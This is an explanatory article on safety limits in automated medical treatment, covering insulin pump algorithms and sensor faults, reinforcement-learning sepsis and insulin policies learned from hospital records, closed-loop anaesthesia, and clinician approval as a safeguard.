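Unlike a fixed cap on the dose, a rule that stops insulin delivery when glucose is forecast to fall too low protects the patient only if the sensor and the forecast are roughly right. The pump must also stop delivery early enough, because insulin already under the skin keeps working for hours. The pump cannot remove that insulin, and most pumps carry nothing that raises glucose. If the patient already has too much insulin, stopping delivery may not prevent low glucose.

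### How one pump chooses a dose

Tandem Diabetes Care describes the rules of its Control-IQ algorithm in the user guide for the t:slim X2 pump. The newer Control-IQ+ keeps the same glucose thresholds, according to the company's *t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Control-IQ+ Technology User Guide*. The FDA cleared a version of Control-IQ+ in April 2026 (FDA, *510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026).

The patient wears a sensor that measures glucose in the fluid just under the skin and sends a reading every five minutes. The algorithm forecasts the reading 30 minutes ahead and compares the forecast with a set of thresholds. The user can change these thresholds only by switching on a sleep or exercise mode.

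| Action | Usual threshold (mg/dL) | Sleep | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop background insulin | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| Reduce background insulin | 112.5 | 112.5 | 140 |
| Increase background insulin | 160 | 120 | 160 |
| Give a correction dose | 180 | never | 180 |

When the glucose forecast lies between the thresholds for reducing and increasing insulin, the pump delivers the background rate that the patient's clinician chose. If the forecast is above that range, the pump raises the rate, up to a calculated maximum. If the forecast reaches 180 mg/dL while the rate is already raised, the pump adds a correction dose aimed at 110 mg/dL. This dose is 60% of the full correction, according to Cambridge University Hospitals.

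The pump applies several dose limits in addition to the glucose rules. An automatic correction cannot exceed 6 units, and the pump gives at most one an hour. It also waits an hour after any dose the patient has ordered before giving a correction. If total delivery over two hours reaches half of the patient's usual daily insulin and stays there for 20 minutes, the pump suspends delivery for at least five minutes.

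The rule that stops background insulin does not stop doses the patient orders, including meal doses, so a patient who overestimates the carbohydrate in a meal can still cause low blood sugar. With a background rate of 1 unit an hour, the pump would have to deliver no insulin for three hours to offset 3 excess units.

### Insulin that is still acting

Insulin on board is the amount already delivered that has yet to act. The pump estimates it from its delivery record. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by *F*, known as the correction factor, and the patient has *B* units on board. Ignoring food and exercise, a new dose *u* keeps glucose at or above 70 mg/dL only if

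*G* − *F* × (*u* + *B*) ≥ 70, or *u* ≤ (*G* − 70) / *F* − *B*.

Suppose a patient has a glucose of 230 mg/dL, a correction factor of 40 mg/dL per unit, and 1.5 units of insulin on board from an earlier dose. Bringing glucose down to 110 takes 120 / 40 = 3 units in total. A new dose of 3 units is half the 6-unit cap on automatic corrections, so a dose limit alone would allow it. But together with the 1.5 units on board, it would lower glucose by 180, to 50 mg/dL. The formula gives a maximum dose of 2.5 units. Subtracting the insulin on board from the correction gives 1.5 units, which would bring the patient to 110. If the pump used the same figures and gave 60% of the 1.5 units, the automatic dose would be 0.9 units.

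With 4 units on board, the maximum falls to zero. With 5 units, the patient's glucose is heading for 30 mg/dL even if the pump delivers no more insulin, so no permitted dose satisfies the constraint. The only remedy is for the patient to eat carbohydrate. The pump therefore sounds an alert when it forecasts a reading below 70 within 15 minutes, and the guide tells the patient to eat and to check with a blood glucose meter.

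The dose caps are loose for the same patient. Six units would lower glucose by 240 mg/dL, more than the starting value. If the patient normally uses 50 units a day, the two-hour cap is 25 units, enough to lower glucose by 1,000 mg/dL. Such caps can stop a runaway fault before it empties the cartridge, but they don't ensure that an individual dose is safe.

The estimate of insulin on board can be wrong. It assumes a particular duration of action, but absorption varies with the infusion site and exercise. It also omits insulin from other sources, and Tandem warns that a patient who injects or inhales insulin while using the pump may receive too much. The estimate can be too high if a patient takes the pump off without suspending delivery, because the algorithm keeps dosing and counts insulin that never reaches the body.

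### When the readings stop

For the first 20 minutes without sensor readings, Control-IQ continues to adjust the background insulin rate and can still give correction doses. After that, the pump returns to the clinician's preset background rate, limited to 3 units an hour, and sounds an alert. Automatic dosing resumes when sensor readings return.

Stopping insulin completely is dangerous because the pump contains only rapid-acting insulin. With no long-acting dose to rely on, the patient may develop ketoacidosis. The preset rate is a compromise between this risk and the risk of low blood glucose. While it runs, the pump has no forecast and cannot suspend delivery before a low, so the patient depends on a fixed dose chosen at an earlier clinic visit.

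The preset background insulin rate that the pump falls back on when the sensor drops out may be out of date. While the sensor works, the algorithm compensates for a rate that has become too high or too low, and the patient may never notice the error. A growing child's needs can change within weeks, so clinicians should review the preset rate even when the automatic results look good.

### Randomised trials

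The longest randomised trial of Control-IQ assigned 168 people aged 14 or over to the automated system or to a pump and sensor without automatic dosing, and all of them completed the six-month trial. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that time in range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ, a gain of 2.4 hours a day, and stayed at 59% in the comparison group. Because both groups had pumps and sensors, the difference mainly reflects the automation.

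*Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pools seven randomised trials and finds an average gain in time in range of 11.75 percentage points, or about 2.8 hours a day, and a fall of 0.38 percentage points in HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over two to three months. The HbA1c result matters because it does not depend on the sensor. Time in range comes from the same kind of sensor that controls the pump, so a biased sensor could distort both the treatment and its apparent success.

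Time below 70 mg/dL during the day did not fall significantly in the pooled trials. The average reduction was 0.22 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a reduction of 0.50 to an increase of 0.06. Most of the gain in time in range therefore came from fewer high readings. Suspending insulin before a low probably contributes to this indirectly, because an algorithm that can cut insulin later can give more when glucose is high with less risk of causing a low.

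Severe hypoglycaemia is too rare for trials of this size to measure well. According to Tandem's guide, nobody in the Control-IQ or comparison groups had an episode in either the six-month trial or a 16-week trial in 101 children aged 6 to 13. The 190 Control-IQ users in those trials used it for a combined total of about 80 years. Zero episodes in 80 patient-years is compatible with a true rate of nearly 4 per 100 patient-years. One Control-IQ user developed ketoacidosis after the infusion site failed, so the insulin the algorithm ordered did not reach the patient.

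Automation had a clearer effect on lows when compared with injections. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* describes a six-month trial of two older Medtronic systems, the MiniMed 670G and 770G, at 32 centres. Among the 142 participants who started with an HbA1c of 8% or less, those on the automated systems spent 4.8 percentage points less time below 70 mg/dL, or over an hour less per day. Severe hypoglycaemia occurred at a rate of 1.82 per 100 patient-years with automation, which is about one episode among 129 people over six months. Some of the people on injections had no continuous sensor, so the trial cannot separate the algorithm's effect from that of the rest of the treatment.

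For young children, some of the evidence comes from studies with no comparison group. *Closed-loop therapy* lists a 13-week study of the Omnipod 5 in 80 children aged 2 to 5. Their time in range rose from 57.2% to 68.1%, and their time below range fell from 3.4% to 2.5%. In 35 children aged 2 to 6 on Medtronic's 780G, time in range rose from 58.3% to 66.6%, but time below range barely changed, from 3.0% to 3.2%.

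Researchers have more recently tested these systems in type 2 diabetes, in which the body still makes some insulin but responds to it poorly. Fitness, Health and Nutrition's *An Insulin Pump That Doses Itself, Tested in Type 2 Diabetes* (2026) describes a 13-week trial in 319 adults. HbA1c fell from 8.2% to 7.3% in the two-thirds who switched to automated delivery, and ended at 7.7% in those who kept their usual treatment and also wore a sensor. Di Molfetta, Di Gioia and colleagues note in *Efficacy and Safety of Automated Insulin Delivery* (2026) that studies in type 2 diabetes remain few and often small.

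### Results in everyday use

Rare events are easier to study with more patients and longer follow-up. The CLIO study followed Control-IQ users for 12 months, and *Real-World Use of Control-IQ Technology Is Associated with a Lower Rate* reports fewer cases of severe hypoglycaemia and ketoacidosis than in historical data. Adults averaged more than 70% of their time in range and children more than 60%. For context, the paper cites the long-term follow-up of an older US trial of intensive insulin treatment, in which severe hypoglycaemia occurred 35 to 40 times per 100 patient-years.

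That older figure is a poor benchmark for the algorithm, because insulins, sensors and training have all improved since. People who choose an automated pump and agree to join a study of it may also manage their diabetes better than average. CLIO's results make it unlikely that Control-IQ causes a large increase in severe lows, but they cannot show how much of the reduction came from the algorithm.

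In *Insulin delivery characteristics and glycemic control in older adults*, 97 people aged 60 to 90 using the MiniMed 780G spent an average of 76.1% of their time in the target glucose range and only 1.1% below it. They had used automated insulin delivery for almost three years on average, so the sample leaves out people who tried it and gave up.

### What the pumps learn

Control-IQ changes the dose every few minutes, but it adjusts little of the rule it uses to do so. The clinician sets the background rate, the correction factor and the amount of insulin per gram of carbohydrate, and the glucose thresholds are the same for everyone. The algorithm does keep its own estimate of total daily insulin, based on what the pump has delivered. It uses this estimate, the correction factor and insulin on board to calculate the maximum background rate.

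Part of the dose limit therefore changes with the patient's estimated daily insulin use. If someone needs more insulin for several days because of an infection, the maximum rate can rise to match. It could also rise wrongly if a sensor reads too high, because the pump then delivers more insulin, which raises the estimate of daily use. The two-hour cap does not change this way, because it uses the daily total that somebody typed into the pump. That total must be between 10 and 100 units in the older software and between 5 and 200 in Control-IQ+. Tandem advises updating it at clinic visits.

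The Omnipod 5, which caps its background rate, and the iLet, which starts from body weight alone, adapt more than this. All of these systems take days to adapt, but their rules for reducing or stopping insulin respond within minutes. A wrong estimate can therefore persist for some time, and the fast rules have to protect the patient until it improves.

### Pumps without meal announcements

Most current systems still need the patient to announce meals and exercise, as Isaacs (2026) notes in *Diabetes Dialogue* when introducing a new consensus definition of a fully closed loop. They need these announcements because insulin takes time to act. A meal starts to raise glucose within minutes, while injected insulin takes much longer to reach its full effect. A pump that waits for the sensor to show the rise therefore doses too late. If it gives a large dose to catch up, much of that insulin will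 still be acting after the meal has been absorbed.

Medtronic's former diabetes business has tested a new algorithm, MiniMed Vivera, in 24 adults with type 1 diabetes. Participants used it for three consecutive three-week phases, the first with full meal announcements. According to Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, the results suggest that it may keep glucose on target even without announcements. Practice with the system could have improved results in the later phases. The test also covered only about four patient-years, far too few to estimate the rate of severe lows.

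Researchers in Cambridge have run randomised trials of CamAPS HX, a fully automated system, in people with type 2 diabetes. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial in 26 adults who needed dialysis. Each spent 20 days on the system and 20 on usual insulin treatment, in random order. Time in range averaged 52.8% with the system and 37.7% with usual treatment. Median time below 70 mg/dL was 0.1% with the system and 0.2% with usual treatment. A second trial, in 28 adults, used two eight-week periods.

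One participant in the dialysis trial had severe hypoglycemia during the closed-loop period, while the algorithm was not running. The episode should not be blamed on the control rule, but it belongs in the safety record because patients receive the whole system, including when automation is off. The system also used a faster-acting insulin, which may account for some of the benefit.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and reward, could in principle learn to handle unannounced meals. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* describes an algorithm that combines such a controller with model predictive control, which plans doses using a forecast, and adds a separate limit on what the controller may deliver. The tests used 10 simulated adults and 10 simulated children. Safe Bayesian optimisation of insulin doses has also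 been studied in simulation.

### Simulated patients

The universities of Virginia and Padova developed the standard simulator for this work. In 2008 the FDA accepted it as a substitute for animal tests of closed-loop insulin algorithms, according to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*. Its equations describe how the stomach, blood and tissues handle glucose and insulin, and it adds errors typical of sensors and pumps. Kovatchev and colleagues created 300 virtual patients for it (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) by drawing values for the equations' parameters from the range seen in people with type 1 diabetes.

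According to *Diabetes Technology*, a developer can connect any algorithm to these virtual patients and simulate a day of treatment in less than two seconds. The developer can give a virtual child a triple dose of insulin or disconnect the sensor overnight, which no ethics committee would permit with a real child. The simulator also provides the true glucose value at every moment, so a researcher can check whether an algorithm kept true glucose above 70 mg/dL. Trials in people usually have to rely on sensor readings.

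Simulation tests are good at ruling algorithms out. An algorithm that makes glucose swing up and down in a simulated adult after an ordinary lunch does not need to be tried on a person. Passing a simulation test is weaker evidence, and *Diabetes Technology* warns that good performance in simulation does not guarantee good performance in people. The FDA's decision let simulation replace only the animal stage, so developers still had to run human trials.

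The simulator's history shows how an omission can make an algorithm look better than it is. In the 2008 and 2013 versions, the body's response to insulin did not vary over the day, so the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. Many real patients need more insulin in the early morning. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* reports that the 2017 version added this variation. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* used version 3.2, a commercial release that lacks it, and acknowledges that this can limit what simulations with several meals show.

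An algorithm tuned on simulated patients whose insulin sensitivity stays constant could pass every test in the simulator and still cause low blood sugar at the time of day when a real patient is most sensitive to insulin. Adding more simulated patients would not reveal the problem if their sensitivity were also constant. The risk is greater for a controller that learns inside the simulator, because it may learn to rely on patterns that real patients lack. Simulated sensor errors are limited in the same way, because they include only the kinds of fault that the simulator's designers thought of.

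### Sensors that read too low

On 24 November 2025, Abbott announced that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors could give readings below the true value. Abbott (2025) traced the fault to one production line and estimated that it affected about 3 million sensors in the United States, about half of which had already expired or been used. The company had received reports of 736 severe adverse events worldwide, including 57 in the United States, and seven deaths, all outside the United States. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists 860 reported serious injuries and seven deaths as of 7 January 2026. Reuters reported that the agency put the recall in Class I, its most serious category, on 14 January.

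People reported these events as possibly linked to the fault, but the totals do not establish that the sensors caused each one. The totals also do not give a rate of injury, because the 3 million sensors were in the United States and most of the injuries happened in other countries. The US figures alone are 57 events for roughly 1.5 million sensors used or expired, or about one in 26,000, but some harm must have gone unreported and not every sensor from the line was necessarily faulty.

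The FDA warns that someone who sees a false low may eat carbohydrate they don't need, or skip or delay insulin. A person who injects insulin by hand usually also takes a long-acting dose once or twice a day, which continues to work if they skip a correction because of a false reading.

An automated pump can also withhold the background insulin. The Libre 3 Plus sensor works with the t:slim X2 pump, according to Tandem Diabetes Care's *Control-IQ+ Technology*, so a fault of this kind can affect an automated controller. The published totals do not separate injured people who used automated pumps from those who dosed by hand, but the pump's rules show how it would respond to such a fault.

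If the sensor always reads 60 mg/dL too low, the pump adjusts insulin to keep the reading between 112.5 and 160 mg/dL, which holds the patient's true glucose between 172.5 and 220. It stops background insulin when it forecasts a reading of 70, although true glucose would then be 130. The patient is under-treated, but the feedback loop still works because a rise in true glucose raises the reading and eventually brings more insulin. The pump's records would show the patient in range all day.

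Now suppose that the sensor is stuck at 65 mg/dL. The pump stops background insulin, true glucose climbs and the reading stays where it is, so delivery never resumes. The rule meant to prevent hypoglycaemia would push the patient towards ketoacidosis. None of the other protections in Control-IQ would correct this:

- Caps on the dose have no effect, because the dose is zero.
- The fallback mode does not start, because readings are still arriving.
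- The high-glucose alert does not sound, because it requires a reading above 200.

The low-glucose alert would sound and advise the patient to eat carbohydrate and check with a meter. The check would reveal the problem, but eating without checking would make it worse. The faulty reading can also affect doses the patient orders, because the pump automatically enters sensor values into the dose calculation. CLIO found no extra hypoglycaemia from this automatic entry, but it studied sensors in normal use, so its results provide little evidence about a manufacturing fault.

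A sensor that reads too high is dangerous sooner than one that reads too low. If it read 60 mg/dL too high, the pump would hold true glucose between 52.5 and 100 mg/dL and would not stop background insulin until its forecast corresponded to a true value of 10 mg/dL. Tandem tells patients not to use Control-IQ while taking hydroxyurea, a drug for sickle cell disease and some cancers, because it raises sensor readings above true glucose. The pump could then give too much background insulin and unnecessary correction doses, and the low-glucose alert might not sound.

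Abbott said in its press announcement that internal testing identified the fault. In its notice to customers, *Urgent Medical Device Correction*, it added that it learned of the fault from users who reported incorrect low readings. Both accounts can be true if the reports prompted the tests. Abbott and the FDA advise patients to use a blood glucose meter when the sensor reading does not match their symptoms or expectations, which gives them a second measurement that the fault cannot affect.

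If a pump has delivered no background insulin for several hours and the reading is still low, it could prompt the patient for a meter reading before continuing to withhold insulin. The sensor may be wrong, although recent exercise or a large earlier dose could also explain the low reading. Tandem advertises that, unlike other systems, Control-IQ+ does not drop out of automatic mode because of persistent highs or lows. Staying in automatic mode helps a patient whose low is real, because the pump continues to withhold insulin, but it prolongs the error if the sensor is stuck.

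## Limits set by clinicians' approval and past practice in hospital care

Many hospital algorithms recommend treatments that patients receive only if a clinician approves. The clinician can catch errors in each dose that the algorithm cannot detect, much as a pump user can by checking a suspicious sensor reading with a meter. Developers also restrict some algorithms to treatments that doctors have often given to similar patients.

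The restriction to past practice can take the form of a simple formula. Let *π*d(*a* | *s*) be the share of occasions on which doctors gave treatment *a* to patients in condition *s*. The algorithm may choose *a* only if

*π*d(*a* | *s*) ≥ *p*.

With *p* = 5%, the algorithm cannot give a dose that doctors gave to only 3 of 100 similar patients, even if all three recovered. Clinician approval has no such formula, because the clinician judges each case individually.

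### Learning a treatment policy from hospital records

Researchers have studied these limits mostly in sepsis, in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure can fall dangerously. Doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but they disagree about how to balance the two. More than 40% of patients with septic shock, the severe form of sepsis, die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*.

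Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used reinforcement learning to search for a better balance. They could not let a program experiment on patients, so it learned from the records of 17,083 people treated in intensive care in Boston. The method needs four ingredients:

- **States.** The researchers cut each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and sorted the blocks into 750 groups with similar measurements.
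- **Actions.** Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor make 25 possible treatments.
- **Transitions.** For each state and action, the records show how often patients moved to each of the other states.
- **Rewards.** A patient who was alive after 90 days earned +100, and one who died earned −100.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Leaving aside a small discount for later outcomes, the value of action *a* in state *s* is

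*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *V*(*s*′),

where *P* is the probability of moving to state *s*′ and *V*(*s*′) is the value of the best action available there. The program repeats this calculation until the values settle, then picks the highest-valued action in each state.

A program that learns from hospital records can misjudge actions that doctors seldom took. Suppose doctors gave a high dose of a drug to 400 patients in some state and 160 died, while two patients received none and both lived. Recorded survival is 60% with the drug and 100% without it, so the program withholds the drug. But two survivors out of two are compatible with a true survival rate as low as 16%, and those two may have been less ill in ways nobody recorded. The Boston records contain, on average, only about 13 observations for each of the 18,750 combinations of 750 states and 25 actions, so a program that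 looks for the highest value will tend to choose combinations that had good results by chance.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) describe an example of this in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. Policies they trained on data from 19,275 sepsis patients tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so minimal treatment, which had rarely been tried on them, looked better. The researchers advise considering only decisions that doctors have made often enough to evaluate, which is the reason for the 5% rule above.

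### Scoring a policy that nobody has followed

Before anyone uses a learned policy, researchers estimate how patients would have fared under it. This is off-policy evaluation, and the usual method is importance sampling. Each patient in the records gets a weight,

*w* = the product, over all decisions, of *π*e(*a* | *s*) / *π*d(*a* | *s*),

where *π*e is the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment the patient received. The estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' rewards. A policy that always picks one action per state gives every other action a probability of zero, so a single disagreement between doctor and policy removes the patient from the calculation.

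Few patients pass this filter. If doctors agree with the policy half the time and a stay involves 13 decisions, only one patient in 8,192 receives treatment that matches the policy throughout. Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 patients in their test data, but on average only 25 of them counted towards the learned policy's score. Those patients stayed for 3.7 blocks, compared with the usual 13. Even for a policy that always copied the doctors' most common action, only 167 patients counted.

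The filter also favours mild cases. In the same data, a policy of never treating anyone scored best under one standard estimator, because the only patients who matched it were those well enough to need no treatment. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes the same problem and avoids such scores for sepsis.

A simpler check was no better. Komorowski and colleagues had reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's advice. Gottesman and colleagues plotted the same graph for their own policy and found the same pattern, but they also got similar curves for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so for almost any policy that recommends modest doses, patients whose doses differed greatly from its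 advice will have done badly.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that the no-drug policy usually outscored the doctors in the original paper's results. They argued that the evaluation ignored hard cases, because a patient's death did not count against the AI policy if the policy had disagreed with the doctor. They also objected to the four-hour blocks. Blood pressure can collapse, respond to a vasopressor and recover within one block, and the block's summary then shows a patient with normal pressure who received the drug.

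Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the no-drug score is meaningless because it reflects only the healthiest patients. Their policy gave more vasopressor on average than doctors did, so it did not amount to withholding treatment. They accepted that four-hour time steps were coarse, and stressed that the system was far from ready for clinical use.

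The reply shows that the program had not just learned to do nothing. The score is still doubtful, because the same filter discards every patient whose doctor departed from the AI policy. Komorowski and colleagues also simulated 2.5 million patient courses under the doctors' policy and obtained a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. This agreement supports the model where records are plentiful, but it is little evidence that the model is accurate for treatments doctors avoided.

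One piece of the critics' evidence was also weak, because it came from a single patient and a different model from the one they were criticizing. Jeter and colleagues trained their own version on 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, using one-hour blocks, and showed it withholding drugs for hours from a patient with low blood pressure.

### How much protection past practice gives

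Komorowski and colleagues placed a restriction of this kind on the AI Clinician by excluding rare actions. They report that in 513 of the 750 states doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time, which leaves 237 states, nearly a third, where doctors had taken it 5% of the time or less. A developer who wanted *p* = 5% as a safety constraint would have to enforce it in every state.

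The restriction also depends on what counts as a similar patient. Gottesman and colleagues sorted their patients into 100 groups, learned a policy, then repeated the sorting from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%. If the groups shift this much, the same treatment may count as common in one grouping and rare in another. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* found that learned sepsis policies also changed with the choice of inputs, time step, reward and random seed.

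Doses also need to be grouped, and the researchers treated the top quarter as one action. Most sepsis doses are small and a few are very large, so this group covers a wide range. Doctors' frequent use of the lower doses in the group is no evidence that the higher ones are safe.

Even if patients were grouped perfectly, limiting the algorithm to treatments doctors have commonly given similar patients would protect patients only from unfamiliar treatments. If doctors routinely give too much fluid, the algorithm may too. Doctors may also have given a treatment for reasons missing from the record, in which case the patients who commonly received it differ from the current patient.

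### When to start vasopressin

The most prominent recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), narrowed the question to when to start vasopressin. Doctors treating septic shock start with norepinephrine and may add vasopressin as a second drug, but guidelines give little help on timing. The study trained a program on data from 3,608 patients in five Californian hospitals to choose each hour whether to start vasopressin. The program's reward combined survival with blood pressure, organ function, blood lactate and norepinephrine dose, so it received feedback every hour instead of once per stay.

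The researchers then applied the rule to the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals. It would have started vasopressin in 87% of them, while doctors had started it in 31%. It would also have started the drug earlier, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. When doctors' actions matched the rule, the adjusted odds of death in hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

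This study is stronger than the AI Clinician's. It used outside data from many hospitals, divided time into hourly blocks, and included several checks for hidden differences between patients. In one check, the researchers found that agreement with the rule did not predict whether a patient died in an odd-numbered or an even-numbered hour, which should be unrelated to it.

The result is still fragile. An unrecorded factor could explain all of it if that factor raised both agreement with the rule and survival by a little under half, and the data did not include the source of infection or when doctors brought it under control. The association with mortality was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour blocks or gave every part of the reward equal weight. Coarser blocks might hide a real effect, but the weights are a matter of choice. *ABC’S of AI* adds that randomised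 trials of vasopressin and similar drugs found at most a slight reduction in deaths (relative risk 0.95, confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04), so the benefit here is larger than expected. In *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* (CHEST Physician), Natalie Achamallah, an intensive care doctor, said the study does not establish that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

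Limiting each action to those doctors have taken before does not stop the whole course of treatment from becoming unlike anything they have tried. Starting vasopressin is an ordinary decision, but the rule would start it in nearly three times as many patients as doctors did, which is far from ordinary care. Gottesman and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the policy as a whole close to doctors' practice, which also means it can be evaluated on more patients whose actual treatment matched it.

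*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a randomised trial at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho that could settle whether early vasopressin saves lives. Each hospital alternates between starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute and starting it at 0.4. The trial does not test the learned rule, but a clear advantage for the lower threshold would support the rule's earlier use of vasopressin.

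### Insulin recommendations on hospital wards

Learned insulin policies have gone further than tests on records and been tried on patients. Glucose responds within hours and nurses measure it several times a day, so a program gets far more feedback than it would from survival at 90 days. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a system on data from 12,981 inpatients in Shanghai. Its patient model predicts how glucose will respond to a dose, and its policy, trained on those predictions, recommends injections for the next day.

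They kept the policy near past practice with a penalty. In simplified form, training minimised

(loss from poor glucose results) + *ε* × (difference from the doctor's dose).

Like the side-effect penalty proposed for brain stimulation, this discourages unusual doses without forbidding them. The reward also gave the same score of −1 to any glucose below 70 mg/dL, so it did not directly penalize a reading of 35 more than one of 65. The two firm limits were a maximum of 40 units per dose and a doctor's power to reject any recommendation.

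The researchers first tested the system on 40 past patients. Its doses differed from those of an expert panel by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior ones. They then ran a five-day trial in 16 inpatients. Doctors reviewed the plan twice a day and could adopt or reject its recommendations. They adopted 90.2% of them. Mean glucose fell from 200 to 155 mg/dL between the first and last 24 hours, and time in range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. Time below range was 1.2% at the start and 1.3% at the end, and no patient had severe hypoglycaemia.

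The trial had no comparison group, so these results cannot show that the algorithm helped. All the patients ate standard hospital meals and had been admitted to get their glucose under control. When planning the trial, Wang and colleagues assumed that doctors' own adjustments would lower glucose by about 45 mg/dL, the same drop seen with the algorithm.

The randomised trial that followed, *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025), assigned 149 inpatients at three hospitals to insulin doses recommended by the system or chosen by senior specialists. Over five days, patients' glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the system and 73.6% with the specialists. The difference of 2.7 percentage points had a confidence interval from −2.7 to 8.0, which met the trial's preset criterion for non-inferiority, a lower limit above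 −6. Neither group had an episode of severe hypoglycaemia, but the trial could easily have missed a rare harm because only 75 patients used the system, for five days each.

Doctors adopted 752 of the 760 recommendations, so the trial tested the system almost as if it had been automatic. It provides good evidence about the doses but little about the value of having doctors check them.

Both trials took place on specialist diabetes wards and excluded patients with acute complications of diabetes or planned surgery. The same group has registered a trial in 140 patients on general wards, which DecenTrialz's *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Insulin System in Type 2 Diabetes in General Wards* lists as recruiting. Doctors there have less experience with insulin, so they could benefit more from the advice but are less able to spot a bad dose. In a separate trial, *A Randomized Clinical Trial for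 Meal Bolus Decision Using Learning-based Control* (2024), doctors given mealtime dose advice by a learning algorithm also achieved results no worse than usual specialist care. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* reports promising scores for patients recovering from heart surgery, whose insulin needs can change quickly, but these come only from past records and clinicians' reviews.

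### Automatic loops in anaesthesia and intensive care

A doctor can review two insulin plans a day, but an anaesthetic may need adjusting many times an hour. Closed-loop systems in the operating theatre therefore adjust the dose without prior approval, while the anaesthetist supervises and can intervene. The algorithms mostly follow fixed rules, and limits on the dose replace the approval required on the ward.

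Many of these systems use the bispectral index to control propofol, the drug that keeps the patient unconscious. A monitor calculates this index from electrical activity in the brain, and anaesthetists usually aim for 40 to 60. In a randomised trial of 119 children aged 1 to 6, *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children* found that the automatic system kept the index in this range for more of the operation than anaesthetists did by hand. The system also adjusted propofol more often, which is probably part of the reason.

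Automatic control does not always improve on the anaesthetist. *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration* tested a system that adjusted an opioid painkiller during burn surgery, using a monitor of the body's response to pain. The bispectral index, a measure of how deeply unconscious a patient is, was on target for 37% of the time in the automatic group and 43% in the manual group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups spent about half the operation more deeply unconscious than intended. An automatic system protects only the quantity it measures, and this one was not designed to correct the depth of unconsciousness.

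In a 2021 trial of only 38 patients, Joosten and colleagues reported that patients whose vasopressor ran under closed-loop control, with computer guidance on fluids, had low blood pressure for about 1% of their operation, compared with about 21% under manual control. Researchers are also combining loops. *The Development of an Automated Fluid Infusion Management System to Prevent Hypotension* compared automatic with manual fluids in 79 patients while a robotic system adjusted their sedative, painkiller and muscle relaxant. Such loops can interact, because the sedative propofol lowers blood pressure and the fluid system then responds to the fall.

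In 2020, De Bie and colleagues found that automated ventilation kept patients within a preset range of good settings for longer after heart surgery. Time in that range is convenient to measure, but patients care about recovering. A large international trial published in 2026, *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days*, used a more demanding outcome, the number of days in the first 28 that patients were alive and breathing without a ventilator.

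Sedasys, a Johnson & Johnson machine that gave propofol during colonoscopy and similar examinations, shows that safety limits may not decide whether a device stays in use. It tracked oxygen and breathing and regularly prompted the patient to squeeze a handset. If the patient did not respond or oxygen fell, it automatically reduced or stopped the drug, but only a clinician could deepen the sedation. In a trial of 1,000 patients, Pambianco and colleagues (2011) found less oxygen loss with Sedasys than with standard sedation.

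The FDA approved the Sedasys sedation machine in 2013 for relatively healthy adults, on condition that an anaesthesia professional was immediately available. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling it in 2016 because of poor sales, so the withdrawal is not evidence that it harmed patients. Anaesthetists had opposed the machine, and the staffing condition probably reduced the savings hospitals hoped for.

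### Is a clinician's approval a safety constraint?

Approval works as a safety constraint only if clinicians reject the harmful recommendations. If a fraction *h* of recommendations are harmful and clinicians catch a fraction *d* of those, the share that reaches patients is

*h* × (1 − *d*).

Neither number can be calculated from the adoption rate. Suppose 2% of the 760 recommendations in the Shanghai trial, or about 15, had been harmful. The doctors rejected only eight recommendations, so they would have accepted at least seven harmful doses even if all eight rejected doses were harmful. But if all the recommendations were sound, the doctors were right to accept nearly all of them.

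For *d* to be high, the clinician needs time to consider the recommendation, information that the algorithm lacks, and grounds on which to disagree.

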